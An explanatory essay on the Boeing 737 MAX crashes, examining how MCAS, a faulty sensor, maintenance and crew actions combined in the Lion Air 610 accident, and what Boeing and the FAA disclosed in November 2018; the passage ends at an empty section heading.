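# The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the attribution of the first crash to pilots

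## The aircraft, the two crashes and the bodies that investigated them

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle passenger jet that entered service in 2017. Two crashed within five months of each other: Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board the two flights died. On both flights a false reading from one sensor caused flight-control software to move the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to hold it up. After the first crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure. Boeing began to redesign the software, and airlines kept flying the aircraft until the second crash.

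The case is of interest outside aviation because of the months between the crashes, when engineers and regulators had to interpret a first serious accident whose evidence partly implicated the aircraft and partly the people who flew and maintained it. An early failure of an AI system could put people in a similar position, although the comparison has limits.

### The two crashes

US regulators first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX is its twelfth derivative, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month inquiry. The MAX succeeded the 737 Next Generation (NG). The FAA approved the new model on 8 March 2017, and Malindo Air, a Malaysian carrier, flew the MAX's first paying passengers that May, seventeen months before the first fatal crash.

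Flight 610 left Jakarta at about 6:20 in the morning on a short domestic trip to Pangkal Pinang, with 189 people on board. The aircraft was nearly new; Lion Air had operated it only since August. The crew reported a flight control problem to air traffic control, and soon afterwards the aircraft hit the Java Sea. The House committee says the flight lasted 13 minutes, as does *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a notice from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). The recorder times in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), give a slightly shorter flight of about 11 minutes. An Indonesian diver also died during the recovery work.

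Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi 132 days later with 157 people on board. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) puts the start of the take-off roll at 05:37:51 universal time and the end of the recordings at about 05:43:44, just under six minutes later. The aircraft struck a farm field 28 nautical miles south-east of the airport and left a crater about ten metres deep.

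### Trim, angle of attack and the stall warning

A pilot raises or lowers the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves the elevators. These are two panels hinged to the back of the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. On a 737 the whole stabilizer also pivots. Raising its front edge lifts the tail and pushes the nose down, and lowering it brings the nose up.

Trimming the aircraft means setting the stabilizer so that the nose stays where the pilot wants it with little or no force on the column. If the setting is wrong, the pilot has to hold the nose there by pulling or pushing on the column. The certification rules that KNKT reproduces allow a force of up to 75 pounds for a short time with both hands, but only 10 pounds over a long period.

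A scale in the cockpit shows the stabilizer's position in units, from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17 (fully nose-up). At 4 units the stabilizer is level with the body of the aircraft. The Lion Air crew took off at 6.6 units and the Ethiopian crew at 5.6, so a reading of 2 or less in the air meant the stabilizer was pushing the nose down hard.

An electric motor normally moves the stabilizer. Pilots control it with switches on their control wheels, and automatic systems can control it too. Pilots can also move the stabilizer by hand, using a large wheel on each side of the console between them. These wheels turn by themselves whenever the motor moves the stabilizer. Two cutout switches are just behind the thrust levers. Moving either one to its cutout position removes power from the motor, so that neither the pilots' electric switches nor any automatic system can move the stabilizer, and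 the crew must trim with the hand wheels. Pilots use the cutout switches in the runaway stabilizer checklist, the emergency procedure for stabilizer movement that they did not command. Airlines trained 737 NG crews to carry out its first steps from memory.

Angle of attack (AOA) is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the wing loses lift, which is called a stall. The 737 MAX has two AOA sensors, one on each side of the forward fuselage. Each sensor has a small vane that lines up with the airflow and internal devices that measure how far the vane has turned.

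The aircraft's computers use the AOA reading for several purposes, including detecting an approaching stall. When they detect one, the stick shaker, a motor on the control column, shakes the column noisily to warn the pilot. A vane that reads much too high can therefore set off the shaker on its side of the cockpit while the aircraft is flying normally, as happened around lift-off on both accident flights. The computers also use AOA to correct the airspeed and altitude calculated from air pressure, so the same bad vane can make the two pilots' displays show different speeds and altitudes. The crew has no simple way to tell that the stall warning and the mismatched readings have a single cause.

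The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a conventional control function that used no machine learning. It moved the stabilizer nose-down without pilot input when the crew was flying by hand with the wing flaps up and the angle-of-attack (AOA) reading was high. KNKT found that the MAX's larger engines changed its handling at high angles of attack, and that Boeing added MCAS to meet a rule on control forces near a stall and to keep the aircraft similar enough to the 737 NG that pilots could switch without simulator training.

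### Who may certify, ground and investigate

The FAA certified the 737 MAX, which means that it approved the design as meeting US safety rules. A country that imports an aircraft may then check the approval for itself, and Indonesian law requires such a check. According to KNKT, a small team from Indonesia's civil aviation directorate spent ten days at Boeing's plant near Seattle in April 2017, at the same time as teams from Malaysia, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. MCAS came up during Boeing's presentations on the aircraft's systems, and the discussion followed papers that the FAA had drawn up. The Indonesians ran short of time and asked for more. They ended with nine additional requirements, including signs in two languages and a standard for landing on water, but none named MCAS. A visit of that kind probably could not have reopened the FAA's safety analysis, and in practice foreign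 regulators relied heavily on the FAA.

Once an aircraft is in service, a regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, change or operate it in a stated way. Both the FAA and the Indonesian directorate issued one after the Lion Air crash. A regulator can go further and ground the aircraft, and no country has to wait for the FAA to do so. Ethiopia's civil aviation authority stopped Ethiopian Airlines from flying its MAX aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, according to The Aviator's *Ethiopian Airlines Crash ET302 Final Report Missing Details*. But the FAA had certified the design and oversaw its manufacturer, so regulators abroad gave its judgement unusual weight. The worldwide grounding that followed lasted 20 months, according to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24.

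Accident investigators gather evidence, publish findings and make recommendations, which regulators and companies may accept or decline. They cannot certify or ground aircraft themselves. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the country where the crash happened leads the investigation, although it may delegate the work. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built may each appoint a representative. According to *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, a guide from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, a country whose citizens died may send an expert with narrower rights, such as visiting the site and receiving the facts that the lead country releases.

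Indonesia's accident investigation committee, KNKT (NTSC in English), led the Lion Air inquiry, and Ethiopia's bureau led the Ethiopian Airlines inquiry. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is separate from the FAA, took part in both because Boeing designed and built the aircraft in the United States. The NTSB's *Investigation of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302* leaves the release of all investigative information to the two lead countries. The board was still free to make recommendations to its own government, and it issued seven to the FAA about how manufacturers predict pilots' reactions to a failure.

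Australia and Singapore assisted KNKT. In the Ethiopian inquiry, France's investigation bureau, the BEA, read out the flight recorders near Paris. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau lists the national regulator and Ethiopian Airlines among its technical advisers. There was a practical reason to include the airline's engineers and pilots, who knew the aircraft, but this also gave a party with a stake in the findings a place inside the inquiry. The NTSB and the BEA later published their own comments on the Ethiopian report, which is rare.

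The timing of these inquiries matters when judging anyone's conduct between the crashes. Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days and encourages a final one within twelve months. KNKT published its final report in October 2019, more than seven months after the second crash, and the final Ethiopian report is dated 23 December 2022. When the second crash happened on 10 March 2019, the official account of the Lion Air accident was still preliminary. Much that is now settled about MCAS comes from documents and tests that investigators assembled afterwards. People at Boeing or the FAA already knew some of it, but not all.

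### Contributing factors and blame

Annex 13 also makes preventing future accidents the sole objective of an investigation, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, published in the legal journal *Air and Space Law*, argues that this no-blame rule, together with the investigators' independence, gives them the chance to examine crucial evidence. A mechanic or test pilot presumably talks more freely to someone who is not building a case against him.

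Investigators list the factors that contributed to an accident. KNKT defines a contributing factor as any action, omission, event or condition whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. It named nine for flight 610. The list begins with Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to malfunctions and the choice to let MCAS depend on one sensor. It continues with missing guidance for pilots, a cockpit alert that did not work, a badly calibrated replacement sensor, and an incomplete entry in the aircraft's log. The last factor is the crew's difficulty in managing the emergency. KNKT states that the order is chronological and does not show how much each factor contributed, and that its reports are "in no case" meant to imply blame.

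Readers still ranked the factors in KNKT's list by importance. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) used the forbidden word "blamed" in its headline. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), a summary from Cranfield University, reported the conclusion that Boeing had been "the catalyst" for what followed. This is a defensible opinion about the accident, but KNKT listed Boeing's assumptions first because they came first in time.

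Under the definition, each factor is judged separately by whether the accident would have been less likely without it, so a design flaw and a pilot's mistake can both qualify on the same flight. People can accept all nine factors and still disagree about which one most needed fixing, or how quickly. Courts and legislatures have to answer questions that accident investigators decline to answer. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which was free to address such questions, wrote that Boeing had failed in designing the MAX and that the FAA had failed in overseeing Boeing.

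None of this shows where the response to the Lion Air crash went wrong. Boeing and the FAA may have misdescribed the cause by attributing too much of it to pilots and mechanics. Or they may have understood the cause fairly well but misjudged how soon it could bring down another aircraft. Evidence of one error is not necessarily evidence of the other. Telling them apart requires examining what Boeing and the FAA knew, said and did between the Lion Air crash and the second crash on 10 March 2019.

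## Why the evidence from Lion Air 610 supported several explanations

The Lion Air aircraft made eight flights between 26 October 2018 and the crash on the morning of 29 October, and its left angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor had problems on six of them. Mechanics at three airports, two flight crews, a repair shop in Florida and Boeing's designers all contributed to the crash, so an investigator could find good evidence for an explanation that began with any of them.

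### The faults before the replacement

The problem first appeared as missing information on a flight from Tianjin in China to Manado in Indonesia. Amber flags replaced the airspeed and altitude on the captain's display, which happens when the aircraft's computers reject the underlying data as invalid. An engineer in Manado ran a self-test, which passed, then erased the fault message and released the aircraft. The flags came back on the next flight, to Denpasar in Bali. They did not appear on a short return trip to Lombok, but reappeared on the way back to Manado. KNKT later found that a coil inside the sensor had a broken wire that lost contact in the cold. The flags had not appeared on the Lombok trip because the aircraft flew too low for the sensor to get cold.

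In Manado, the maintenance computer now indicated a problem with the angle-of-attack (AOA) signal. The engineer skipped a wiring check because of rain and the risk of lightning, reset some circuit breakers, and the system passed its test again. The next morning the crew asked for a more thorough repair, and the engineer suggested having it done in Denpasar. On the flight there, the captain's speed and altitude readings most likely disappeared as early as engine start, and the automatic throttle disconnected during the take-off roll. Lion Air's procedures required the crew to turn back before take-off, but they continued.

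An engineer in Denpasar decided to replace the sensor and had a spare flown in from Batam. The aircraft was back in service at 20:30 on 28 October. The replacement fixed the original fault, since the flags never returned, but the new sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The computers had detected the old sensor's failure and discarded its data, but they used the new sensor's readings because the values were plausible.

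### Where the replacement sensor came from

Malindo Air had removed this second sensor from an older 737 in August 2017, after similar flags appeared. It went to Xtra Aerospace in Miramar, Florida, where technicians replaced an eroded vane, recalibrated the unit and approved it for service that November. It then spent most of a year in storerooms in Malaysia and Indonesia.

To calibrate such a sensor, a technician locks the vane at zero and turns each of the two internal measuring devices until a test instrument reads 45 degrees. Xtra used an instrument that the manufacturer's manual did not list. The instrument had a switch with a "relative" setting, which subtracts a fixed offset from every reading. In December 2018 investigators at Xtra's workshop calibrated a sensor with the switch on that setting. The resulting sensor was off by 25 degrees across its whole range, and the standard tests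 did not reveal the error. The investigators had picked 25 degrees arbitrarily, and the offset could be almost anything. Xtra had no written instructions for the switch, and the local FAA office had accepted the instrument without them.

Searchers identified no fragment of the accident sensor, so the evidence that Xtra, the repairer, miscalibrated it is indirect. That evidence consists of this demonstration and the recorder data, in which the error is constant from the sensor's first flight. KNKT concluded that Xtra had "most likely" miscalibrated the sensor, which seems fair.

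The FAA (2019) revoked Xtra's repair certificate on 25 October 2019 over repairs to parts outside the company's approved list and, as FlightGlobal reported, incomplete records going back to 2009. News of KNKT's final report came out the same day, so readers could easily take one as confirming the other. According to FierceSensors' *FAA shutters Florida firm supplying faulty Boeing 737 sensor*, Xtra replied that the revocation "is not an indication that Xtra was responsible for the accident", and the company was right on that narrow point.

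The engineer in Denpasar could have caught the error by testing the sensor after fitting it. An engineer without the recommended test fixture can move the vane to three positions and read the angle on a computer. On 15 November 2018 Boeing and the NTSB tried this method with a sensor deliberately set about 33 degrees out. With the vane at zero, the computer showed minus 31.9 degrees, far outside the permitted 5 degrees. The Denpasar log gives the test result as "good" but omits the values, which company procedures required the engineer to record. The engineer later gave investigators photographs as evidence, but those of the test came from a different aircraft, and one of the captain's display showed a time before the spare sensor had arrived. KNKT wrote that it could not determine whether the engineer had performed the test properly.

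### The flight of 28 October

The aircraft left Denpasar for Jakarta at about 22:20 with 182 passengers. The captain had talked to the engineer and knew about the new sensor. His stick shaker started at lift-off and ran for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. He handed control to the first officer, then checked both displays against the standby instrument and found that his own was wrong.

MCAS began to push the nose down once the flaps were up. The first officer found the control column too heavy to hold. The captain noticed that the stabilizer moved nose-down by itself soon after the first officer stopped trimming. He treated this as a runaway stabilizer and used the cutout switches to cut power to the electric trim. A few minutes later he restored the power, and the nose-down movement resumed almost immediately. He cut the power again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.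 According to KNKT, the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 MCAS activations, to reach this solution.

A third pilot, an off-duty first officer qualified on the MAX, was in the cockpit, but accounts of his role differ. In March 2019 the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported, citing two people familiar with the inquiry, that he had correctly diagnosed the problem and told the crew how to disable the system. *Lion Air investigators confirm presence of third pilot* (Creedy, 2019) reported that Indonesian investigators then confirmed he had been aboard. KNKT's final report gives him a smaller role. According to the report, he warned that the aircraft was diving, raised the question of returning to Denpasar, and helped to monitor the flight and the checklists, while the captain identified the runaway. KNKT's account seems to rest largely on the crew's memories, so the matter may never be settled.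 In both versions, the crew had help that the next crew did not have.

The captain flew on to Jakarta because none of the three checklists he had used included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. Boeing's records from 2001 to 2018 contained 30 flights with a stick-shaker activation, and only five, including this one, continued to their destination. KNKT called the decision "highly unusual", given that the stabilizer had also run away.

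After landing, the captain logged three items: the airspeed disagreement, the altitude disagreement, and a warning light for the system that gives the control column its feel. He did not log the stick shaker, the uncommanded stabilizer movement, the use of the cutout switches or the long stretch of manual trimming. The switches were back in their normal position, so the next engineer could not see that they had been used. KNKT attributed the omissions to the captain's incomplete understanding of how the faults were connected. For instance, he believed that the airspeed problem had caused the stick shaker to activate.

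He also filed an electronic safety report that mentioned a trim system "running to the wrong direction". Lion Air's safety department acknowledged it at about 08:30 the next morning, two hours after the crash. A duty manager who received the same text by message thought it was a routine technical problem. Under Indonesian rules, his flight was a serious incident that Lion Air had to report to KNKT.

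Working from the three log entries, the engineer in Jakarta flushed part of the air-pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector, got satisfactory tests and released the aircraft at 02:30. A required leak test was missing, but it would not have exposed a bad AOA sensor. The remaining steps in the manual for those faults would not have exposed one either, because none included checking the AOA value. The AOA DISAGREE alert, a cockpit message that the two sensors' readings differ, would have led the engineer to that check, but it did not work on this aircraft because Boeing's software had tied it to an optional display that Lion Air had not bought.

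### Flight 610 by the minute

Both pilots of flight 610 had more than 5,000 flight hours. The captain had flu, and the first officer had received a call at four in the morning about a schedule change. The voice recording contains no discussion of the previous day's faults. The captain flew, and the first officer handled the radio and checklists. Times below are Jakarta time.

At 06:20, the aircraft lifted off and the captain's stick shaker started. Within about twenty seconds, the first officer called out a configuration warning and an airspeed disagreement and asked whether the captain wanted to return, but the captain did not answer.

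At 06:21, the two altitude readings also disagreed. The first officer asked the controller for the altitude on radar, but radar receives that figure from the aircraft, so the answer could not show which reading was correct. The captain called for the memory items for unreliable airspeed, the steps that pilots must carry out before opening the checklist. The first officer did not perform them. He reported a flight control problem to the controller.

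At 06:22, the crew raised the flaps, and MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for ten seconds, from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain trimmed the nose up and called for flaps again. The aircraft lost about 600 feet.

Between 06:23 and 06:25, the crew had the flaps out. MCAS cannot operate in that configuration, so they had stopped it, presumably without knowing. The first officer spent this time looking for the airspeed checklist and found the page at 06:25:17. By then the flaps were already retracting again, and nobody on the recording discussed why.

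MCAS restarted at 06:25, as soon as the flaps were up. It moved the stabilizer nose-down 21 times in a little over five minutes, and each time the captain trimmed the nose back up. He kept the stabilizer mostly above 5 units and the aircraft near 5,000 feet, but each press of his trim switch also reset MCAS, which could then act again five seconds later.

The first officer read the checklist aloud. To complete it, the crew had to compare airspeeds while the aircraft was steady and in trim, but they could not get it into that state. The controller gave them eight new headings after they first reported trouble, because they had not declared an emergency and local rules did not treat a flight control problem as an emergency. At 06:28 the captain sent for an engineer travelling as a passenger.

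At 06:30:48, the captain asked the first officer to take over for a while but did not mention the trimming. KNKT could not determine whether the captain was unaware of how much he had been trimming, was too busy to explain, or assumed that the first officer would see the need for it.

At 06:31, MCAS ran for eight seconds and moved the stabilizer from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer trimmed up for one second. After the next MCAS activation, he was pulling with 65 pounds of force. He trimmed for four seconds and regained half a unit, then lost two more. He said that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was on the radio asking for other traffic to be kept clear, replied that it was OK. The stabilizer reached 0.3 units, the pull reached 103 pounds and the descent exceeded 10,000 feet a minute. The flight data recording ended at 06:31:54, one minute after the first officer had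 taken control.

KNKT counted at least 26 nose-down commands after the final flap retraction, and at least 34 nose-up inputs by the pilots.

The last minute is serious evidence about the crew. The captain's method had worked for five minutes, and the first officer did not continue it. His training records contained repeated remarks about manual handling, and assessors had also told the captain to improve his teamwork. However, investigators, regulators and company staff recreated the flight in Boeing's engineering simulator in December 2018. Although they knew what was coming, they found the airspeed checklist hard to get through and the controller's calls distracting. After two full MCAS movements with no trim correction, one participant described the column as "too heavy".

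### Nine factors, five explanations

KNKT's nine unranked contributing factors were in substance these:

1. Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond to malfunctions followed industry guidelines but proved wrong.
2. Those assumptions, and an incomplete review of how several cockpit effects would combine, made reliance on one sensor seem acceptable.
3. MCAS relied on one AOA sensor and was therefore vulnerable to a bad reading from it.
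4. Manuals and training contained no guidance on MCAS and lacked detail on the use of trim.
5. The AOA DISAGREE alert did not work, so neither pilots nor mechanics could report or use it.
6. The replacement sensor left an earlier repair with a calibration error that the repairer had not detected.
7. Investigators could not establish that the engineer in Denpasar had tested the sensor properly, and the error remained.
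8. The log did not mention the stick shaker or the runaway stabilizer checklist.
9. The crew could not manage the alerts, the MCAS activations and the radio calls together. KNKT attributed this to the difficulty of the situation and to weaknesses in handling, checklist use and communication that trainers had already noted.

Five of the nine factors concern design, certification or pilot information, but the count means little because factors 2 and 3 could easily be combined. Comparing the main explanations side by side is more useful.

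| Explanation | Evidence | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | No recorded test values in Denpasar; photographs from another aircraft; an incomplete repair procedure in Jakarta | Why one bad reading could move the stabilizer |
| Crew | An earlier crew landed with the same fault; control was lost after the handover | Why the aircraft kept pushing its nose down, and why the remedy was hard to find |
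| Airline | Flights with known faults; slow handling of the safety report; weak follow-up of training problems | Why pilots had no information about MCAS |
| Sensor repairer | A constant 21-degree error; experiments that reproduced this kind of error | Why an error in one part could bring down an aircraft |
| Design | One sensor, repeated activation, no guidance, an inactive alert | How the bad sensor got on board, and why only one of two crews lost control |

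In November 2018 the contrast between the two crews attracted attention. Fortune (2018) reported that the data showed a controllable aircraft, and quoted Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator, who wanted to know why one crew had coped and the next had not, and why Lion Air had not repaired the fault. These were sensible questions, but comparing the two flights draws attention to what differed between them. It can obscure the false reading and MCAS, which were present on both flights and without which neither crew would have faced this emergency. Skill was also not the only difference. The earlier captain knew about the new sensor, gave control to the pilot with good instruments, declared an urgency and had a third pilot to help.

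### What each change would have prevented

Any one of many changes would probably have saved flight 610. Xtra could have calibrated the sensor correctly, or the engineer in Denpasar could have caught the error. The crew on 28 October could have turned back or written a full log entry. Each of these would have protected only that aircraft and left every other MAX unchanged.

Action against the repairer would have had a wider effect. The FAA's *Possible Improper Maintenance by Repair Station Xtra Aerospace, LLC* warned operators that the problem could involve any part the company had approved. But AOA sensors also fail for other reasons. Boeing told KNKT of 25 stick-shaker activations on 737s during or soon after take-off over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, mostly because of AOA failures. That rate, roughly one in ten million hours, is low, but no repair shop could reduce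 it to zero. On 11 November 2018, Lion Air's maintenance company ran the AOA installation test on all of the airline's MAX aircraft. The test could detect a sensor that was already faulty but could not predict later failures. The sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read normally during the take-off roll and began giving wrong readings only after the aircraft had left the ground.

Different actions in the cockpit would also have saved flight 610. The crew could have left the flaps out, used the cutout switches or kept trimming as the captain had. Better information and training could have made such responses more common across the fleet, and KNKT believed that knowing about MCAS would have improved the crew's chances. But protecting the fleet this way would have required every crew to find the right response in time, with the stick shaker running and the displays in conflict. The crew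 of 28 October managed it, but only after 12 MCAS activations and with an extra pilot aboard. A working AOA DISAGREE alert would have helped pilots and especially mechanics on every aircraft that lacked it, but it would not have stopped MCAS.

If MCAS had compared the two sensors and shut off when they disagreed by 21 degrees, it would not have moved the stabilizer on either Lion Air flight, whatever caused the bad reading and whoever was flying. The crews would still have faced the danger of a false stall warning and unreliable airspeed. But of these changes, only this one would have protected the whole fleet without relying on a good repair or a quick diagnosis. This bears on what to fix first, but it doesn't prove that design contributed most to the crash of flight 610.

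### What was public by late November 2018

Searchers recovered the flight data recorder on 1 November, and KNKT published a preliminary report on 28 November. The report showed that the left and right AOA values had differed by about 20 degrees, that automatic trim had repeatedly pushed the nose down while the crew trimmed it up, and that the previous crew had encountered the same behaviour and used the cutout switches. It also included the log entries and the sensor replacement. Its main text did not name MCAS, but the report listed a Boeing bulletin of 6 November whose title attributed uncommanded nose-down trim to erroneous AOA.

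The preliminary report contained no analysis, by design, and both of its recommendations were addressed to Lion Air. KNKT asked the airline to make sure that captains discontinued a flight when the aircraft was no longer airworthy, which the crew of 28 October had not done. It also asked the airline to complete its paperwork properly, because the weight and balance sheet listed five flight attendants when there were six on board. A reader who inferred the cause from the recommendations would have blamed the airline.

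Much of the other evidence emerged later. Searchers did not find the voice recorder until 14 January 2019, so in November 2018 the public did not know about the long search for the checklist or the captain's silence about the trim at the handover. The preliminary report did not mention the third pilot, as the South China Morning Post later noted. Investigators did not demonstrate the calibration error until December. The doubts about the Denpasar test, the details of the inactive alert and Boeing's internal hazard assessment appeared in KNKT's final report.

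Some of these later findings strengthened the case against Boeing's design, while others made the crew and the mechanics look worse than they had in November. The preliminary report had already shown that a bad reading from one sensor accompanied repeated nose-down trim on two consecutive flights with different crews.

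## What Boeing and the FAA told pilots and the public in November 2018

Boeing and the FAA began telling airlines about the fault roughly three weeks before KNKT published its preliminary report. They sent three technical documents between 6 and 10 November. On 27 November Boeing met a pilots' union and issued a public statement. Airlines, pilots and the public received different accounts, and people who relied on Boeing's public statements learned the least about the aircraft.

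### Boeing's bulletin of 6 November

Eight days after the crash, Boeing sent 737 MAX operators and crews a bulletin for the flight crew manual. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes much of it. Boeing said the bulletin was meant to emphasise the procedures in the runaway stabilizer checklist. It wrote that, according to Indonesian investigators, flight 610 had experienced erroneous angle-of-attack data. It warned that a failure while pilots were flying by hand could cause the trim system to push the nose down for up to 10 seconds at a time. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with their electric trim switches, but it might restart 5 seconds after they let go and would keep recurring until they used both cutout switches.

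Boeing's bulletin accurately described how MCAS behaved on both Lion Air flights, and a pilot who remembered it would have known what to do. But it did not name MCAS or explain why a bad angle-of-attack reading would move the stabilizer. A pilot could easily have thought the bulletin described a malfunction of the familiar trim system, when a new function was working as Boeing had designed it, but with false data.

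Boeing also listed nine possible signs of the failure, including the stick shaker, heavier control forces and disagreeing airspeeds. The House committee objects that Boeing did not warn crews that they might face many alerts at once and be too startled to think clearly. That criticism is a little harsh, since Boeing wrote that pilots might see "some or all" of the nine. But Boeing did not indicate how hard it would be to notice the stabilizer movement among the other signs.

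The list included the AOA DISAGREE alert, followed by the words "if the AOA indicator option is installed". Boeing was required to supply a working alert on every MAX, but according to the House committee it had known since August 2017 that the alert worked only on aircraft with the optional indicator. Fewer than one in five aircraft had it. The qualification was accurate, but a pilot would have needed to read it very closely to realise that a standard warning was missing from most of the fleet.

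Boeing gave the public a much shorter version, a five-paragraph statement announcing that it had directed operators to "existing flight crew procedures" for erroneous input from an AOA sensor. The statement did not mention the stabilizer or any nose-down movement. Someone who read only this would have learned that a sensor might fail and that pilots already had a procedure for it.

### The FAA's directive of 7 November

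The next day, the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018) made the procedure mandatory. It took effect on receipt and gave operators three days to add text to two chapters of the flight manual. Crews now had to carry out the runaway stabilizer procedure if the stabilizer moved without a command and any of the listed signs was present.

The FAA warned that one erroneously high AOA reading could cause repeated nose-down commands, which could make the aircraft hard to control and lead to "possible impact with terrain". It also found that the unsafe condition was likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. From 7 November, a legally binding federal document therefore identified the hazard as one of the aircraft type, which counts against any claim that the authorities treated the crash as Lion Air's problem. The document did not mention the crash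 or comment on the flight 610 crew, but the only protection it required was action by pilots.

The new manual text added useful instructions to the existing procedure, in which a pilot first controlled the aircraft with the column and electric trim, and used the cutout switches if the trim moved when the column was relaxed. In a note, the FAA told crews to make sure they used the switches and to leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The crew of 28 October had restored the power once, and the nose-down movement had resumed. The FAA also advised pilots that they could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before cutting the power. The note omitted one detail from Boeing's bulletin, that the movement could restart after 5 seconds.

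One sentence in the directive described MCAS without naming it. The FAA wrote that the MAX "uses a Flight Control Computer command of pitch trim to improve longitudinal handling characteristics". An attentive pilot could have inferred from this that the aircraft had some automatic trim function, but not what triggered it, how far it could move the stabilizer or that it used data from only one sensor at a time.

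The FAA called the directive "interim action" and said it might consider further rules if it later identified a final action. But in written answers after a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in December 2019, the FAA said that when it issued the directive, it had already determined that the permanent action would be to require a design change to address MCAS. The agency gave this account in retrospect, while under heavy criticism, and the directive's wording may be standard. If the account is right, though, airlines could not have learned from the directive that the FAA already thought the design had to change.

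The FAA formally published the directive on 6 December. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) estimated that the directive affected 45 US-registered aircraft and would cost $85 for each, the price of an hour's work on the manual. The explanatory text still did not name MCAS, although newspapers had been writing about it for more than three weeks.

### Why the FAA deleted the name

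An earlier draft of the directive had named MCAS. The New York Times reported in July 2019 that an FAA manager had told engineers at the last minute to remove the only mention of it. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator after the crashes, confirmed the deletion in answers that the House committee quotes. He said that the role of MCAS in the accident was still unclear at the time, and that introducing a name that did not appear in any document available to pilots might confuse a crew in an emergency. The FAA wanted crews to recognise a runaway stabilizer and respond to it "instead of attempting to troubleshoot MCAS".

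The last of these reasons has some merit. A crew losing altitude needs a short procedure that works whatever the cause, and the cutout switches did stop MCAS. The first reason is weaker. The FAA has said that when it issued the directive it knew about MCAS, Boeing had answered its questions about the system, and it believed it had all the information it needed. If the FAA was sure enough of the mechanism to order changes to every MAX flight manual, it could have named MCAS without ruling on what caused the crash.

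It was partly circular to omit the name MCAS on the grounds that pilots did not know it. Pilots did not know the name because Boeing had asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual, and the FAA had agreed in March 2016. In January 2017 the name was also removed from the FAA's own report on MAX pilot training.

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who represented the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society at the same hearing, rejected the FAA's reasoning. She wrote that the directive left pilots with an "insufficient mental model" of MCAS. A mental model is a pilot's understanding of what an automatic system does and when, which allows the pilot to predict its actions and notice when it goes wrong. The FAA had not named the system, explained how it used the sensor, or required any training. Endsley also thought that the list of signs did too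 little to identify an MCAS failure, and that pilots would take longer to diagnose one because the cues differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer.

Flight 610 illustrates her point about the list. An airspeed disagreement was one of the nine signs, but it also has its own checklist, which the first officer was reading while MCAS kept moving the stabilizer. The directive gave later crews a reason to look for a problem beyond the airspeed warning, but only if they connected that warning with the trim.

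Endsley had the benefit of hindsight when she wrote that the directive was "clearly insufficient" to prevent the second crash, but her main argument doesn't depend on hindsight. She and the FAA differed partly because the FAA was thinking of the seconds in which a crew has to act, while she was thinking of the hours beforehand, when a pilot can study a system. The FAA could have kept the emergency drill short and put a page about MCAS elsewhere in the manual.

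### Boeing's message of 10 November

Three days after the directive, Boeing described MCAS by name in a message to all 737 NG and MAX customers and its own field offices, under the subject "Multi-Modal Stall Warning and Pitch Augmentation Operation". Boeing explained that the flight control computer commands MCAS using sensor data, and that MCAS activates when the angle of attack passes a threshold that depends on airspeed and altitude. It also gave the rate and size of the stabilizer movement and described how the movement repeats.

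According to the House committee, Boeing's message to airlines was the first that the vast majority of MAX crews and operators had heard of MCAS. Pilots would see it only if their airline passed it on. Boeing did not mention flight 610 in the message and said it was responding to "many requests for the same information" from operators. The committee concludes that Boeing wrote only under intense pressure from its customers. That seems a reasonable reading of the phrase, although Boeing did answer within two weeks of the crash.

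The contents reached the press within 48 hours. The Seattle Times reported on 12 November that US pilots had not been told about the system, and the Wall Street Journal reported the next day that Boeing had withheld information. *Boeing Didn't Disclose 737 Safety Problem Before Lion Air Crash* (Sherman, 2018) quoted Mike Michaelis, who chaired the safety committee of the American Airlines pilots' union, as telling the Journal that it was "pretty asinine" to put a system on an aircraft and not tell the pilots. A spokesman for the Southwest Airlines pilots' union was calmer, telling reporters that its members knew how to fly the MAX and handle unusual situations, but that more information was a good thing (Fortune, 2018).

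By mid-November, anyone following the news could know that MCAS existed and that investigators suspected it. Boeing's public statement omitted MCAS, but it came out after this coverage, so the omission could not keep the system secret.

### The meeting with American Airlines pilots

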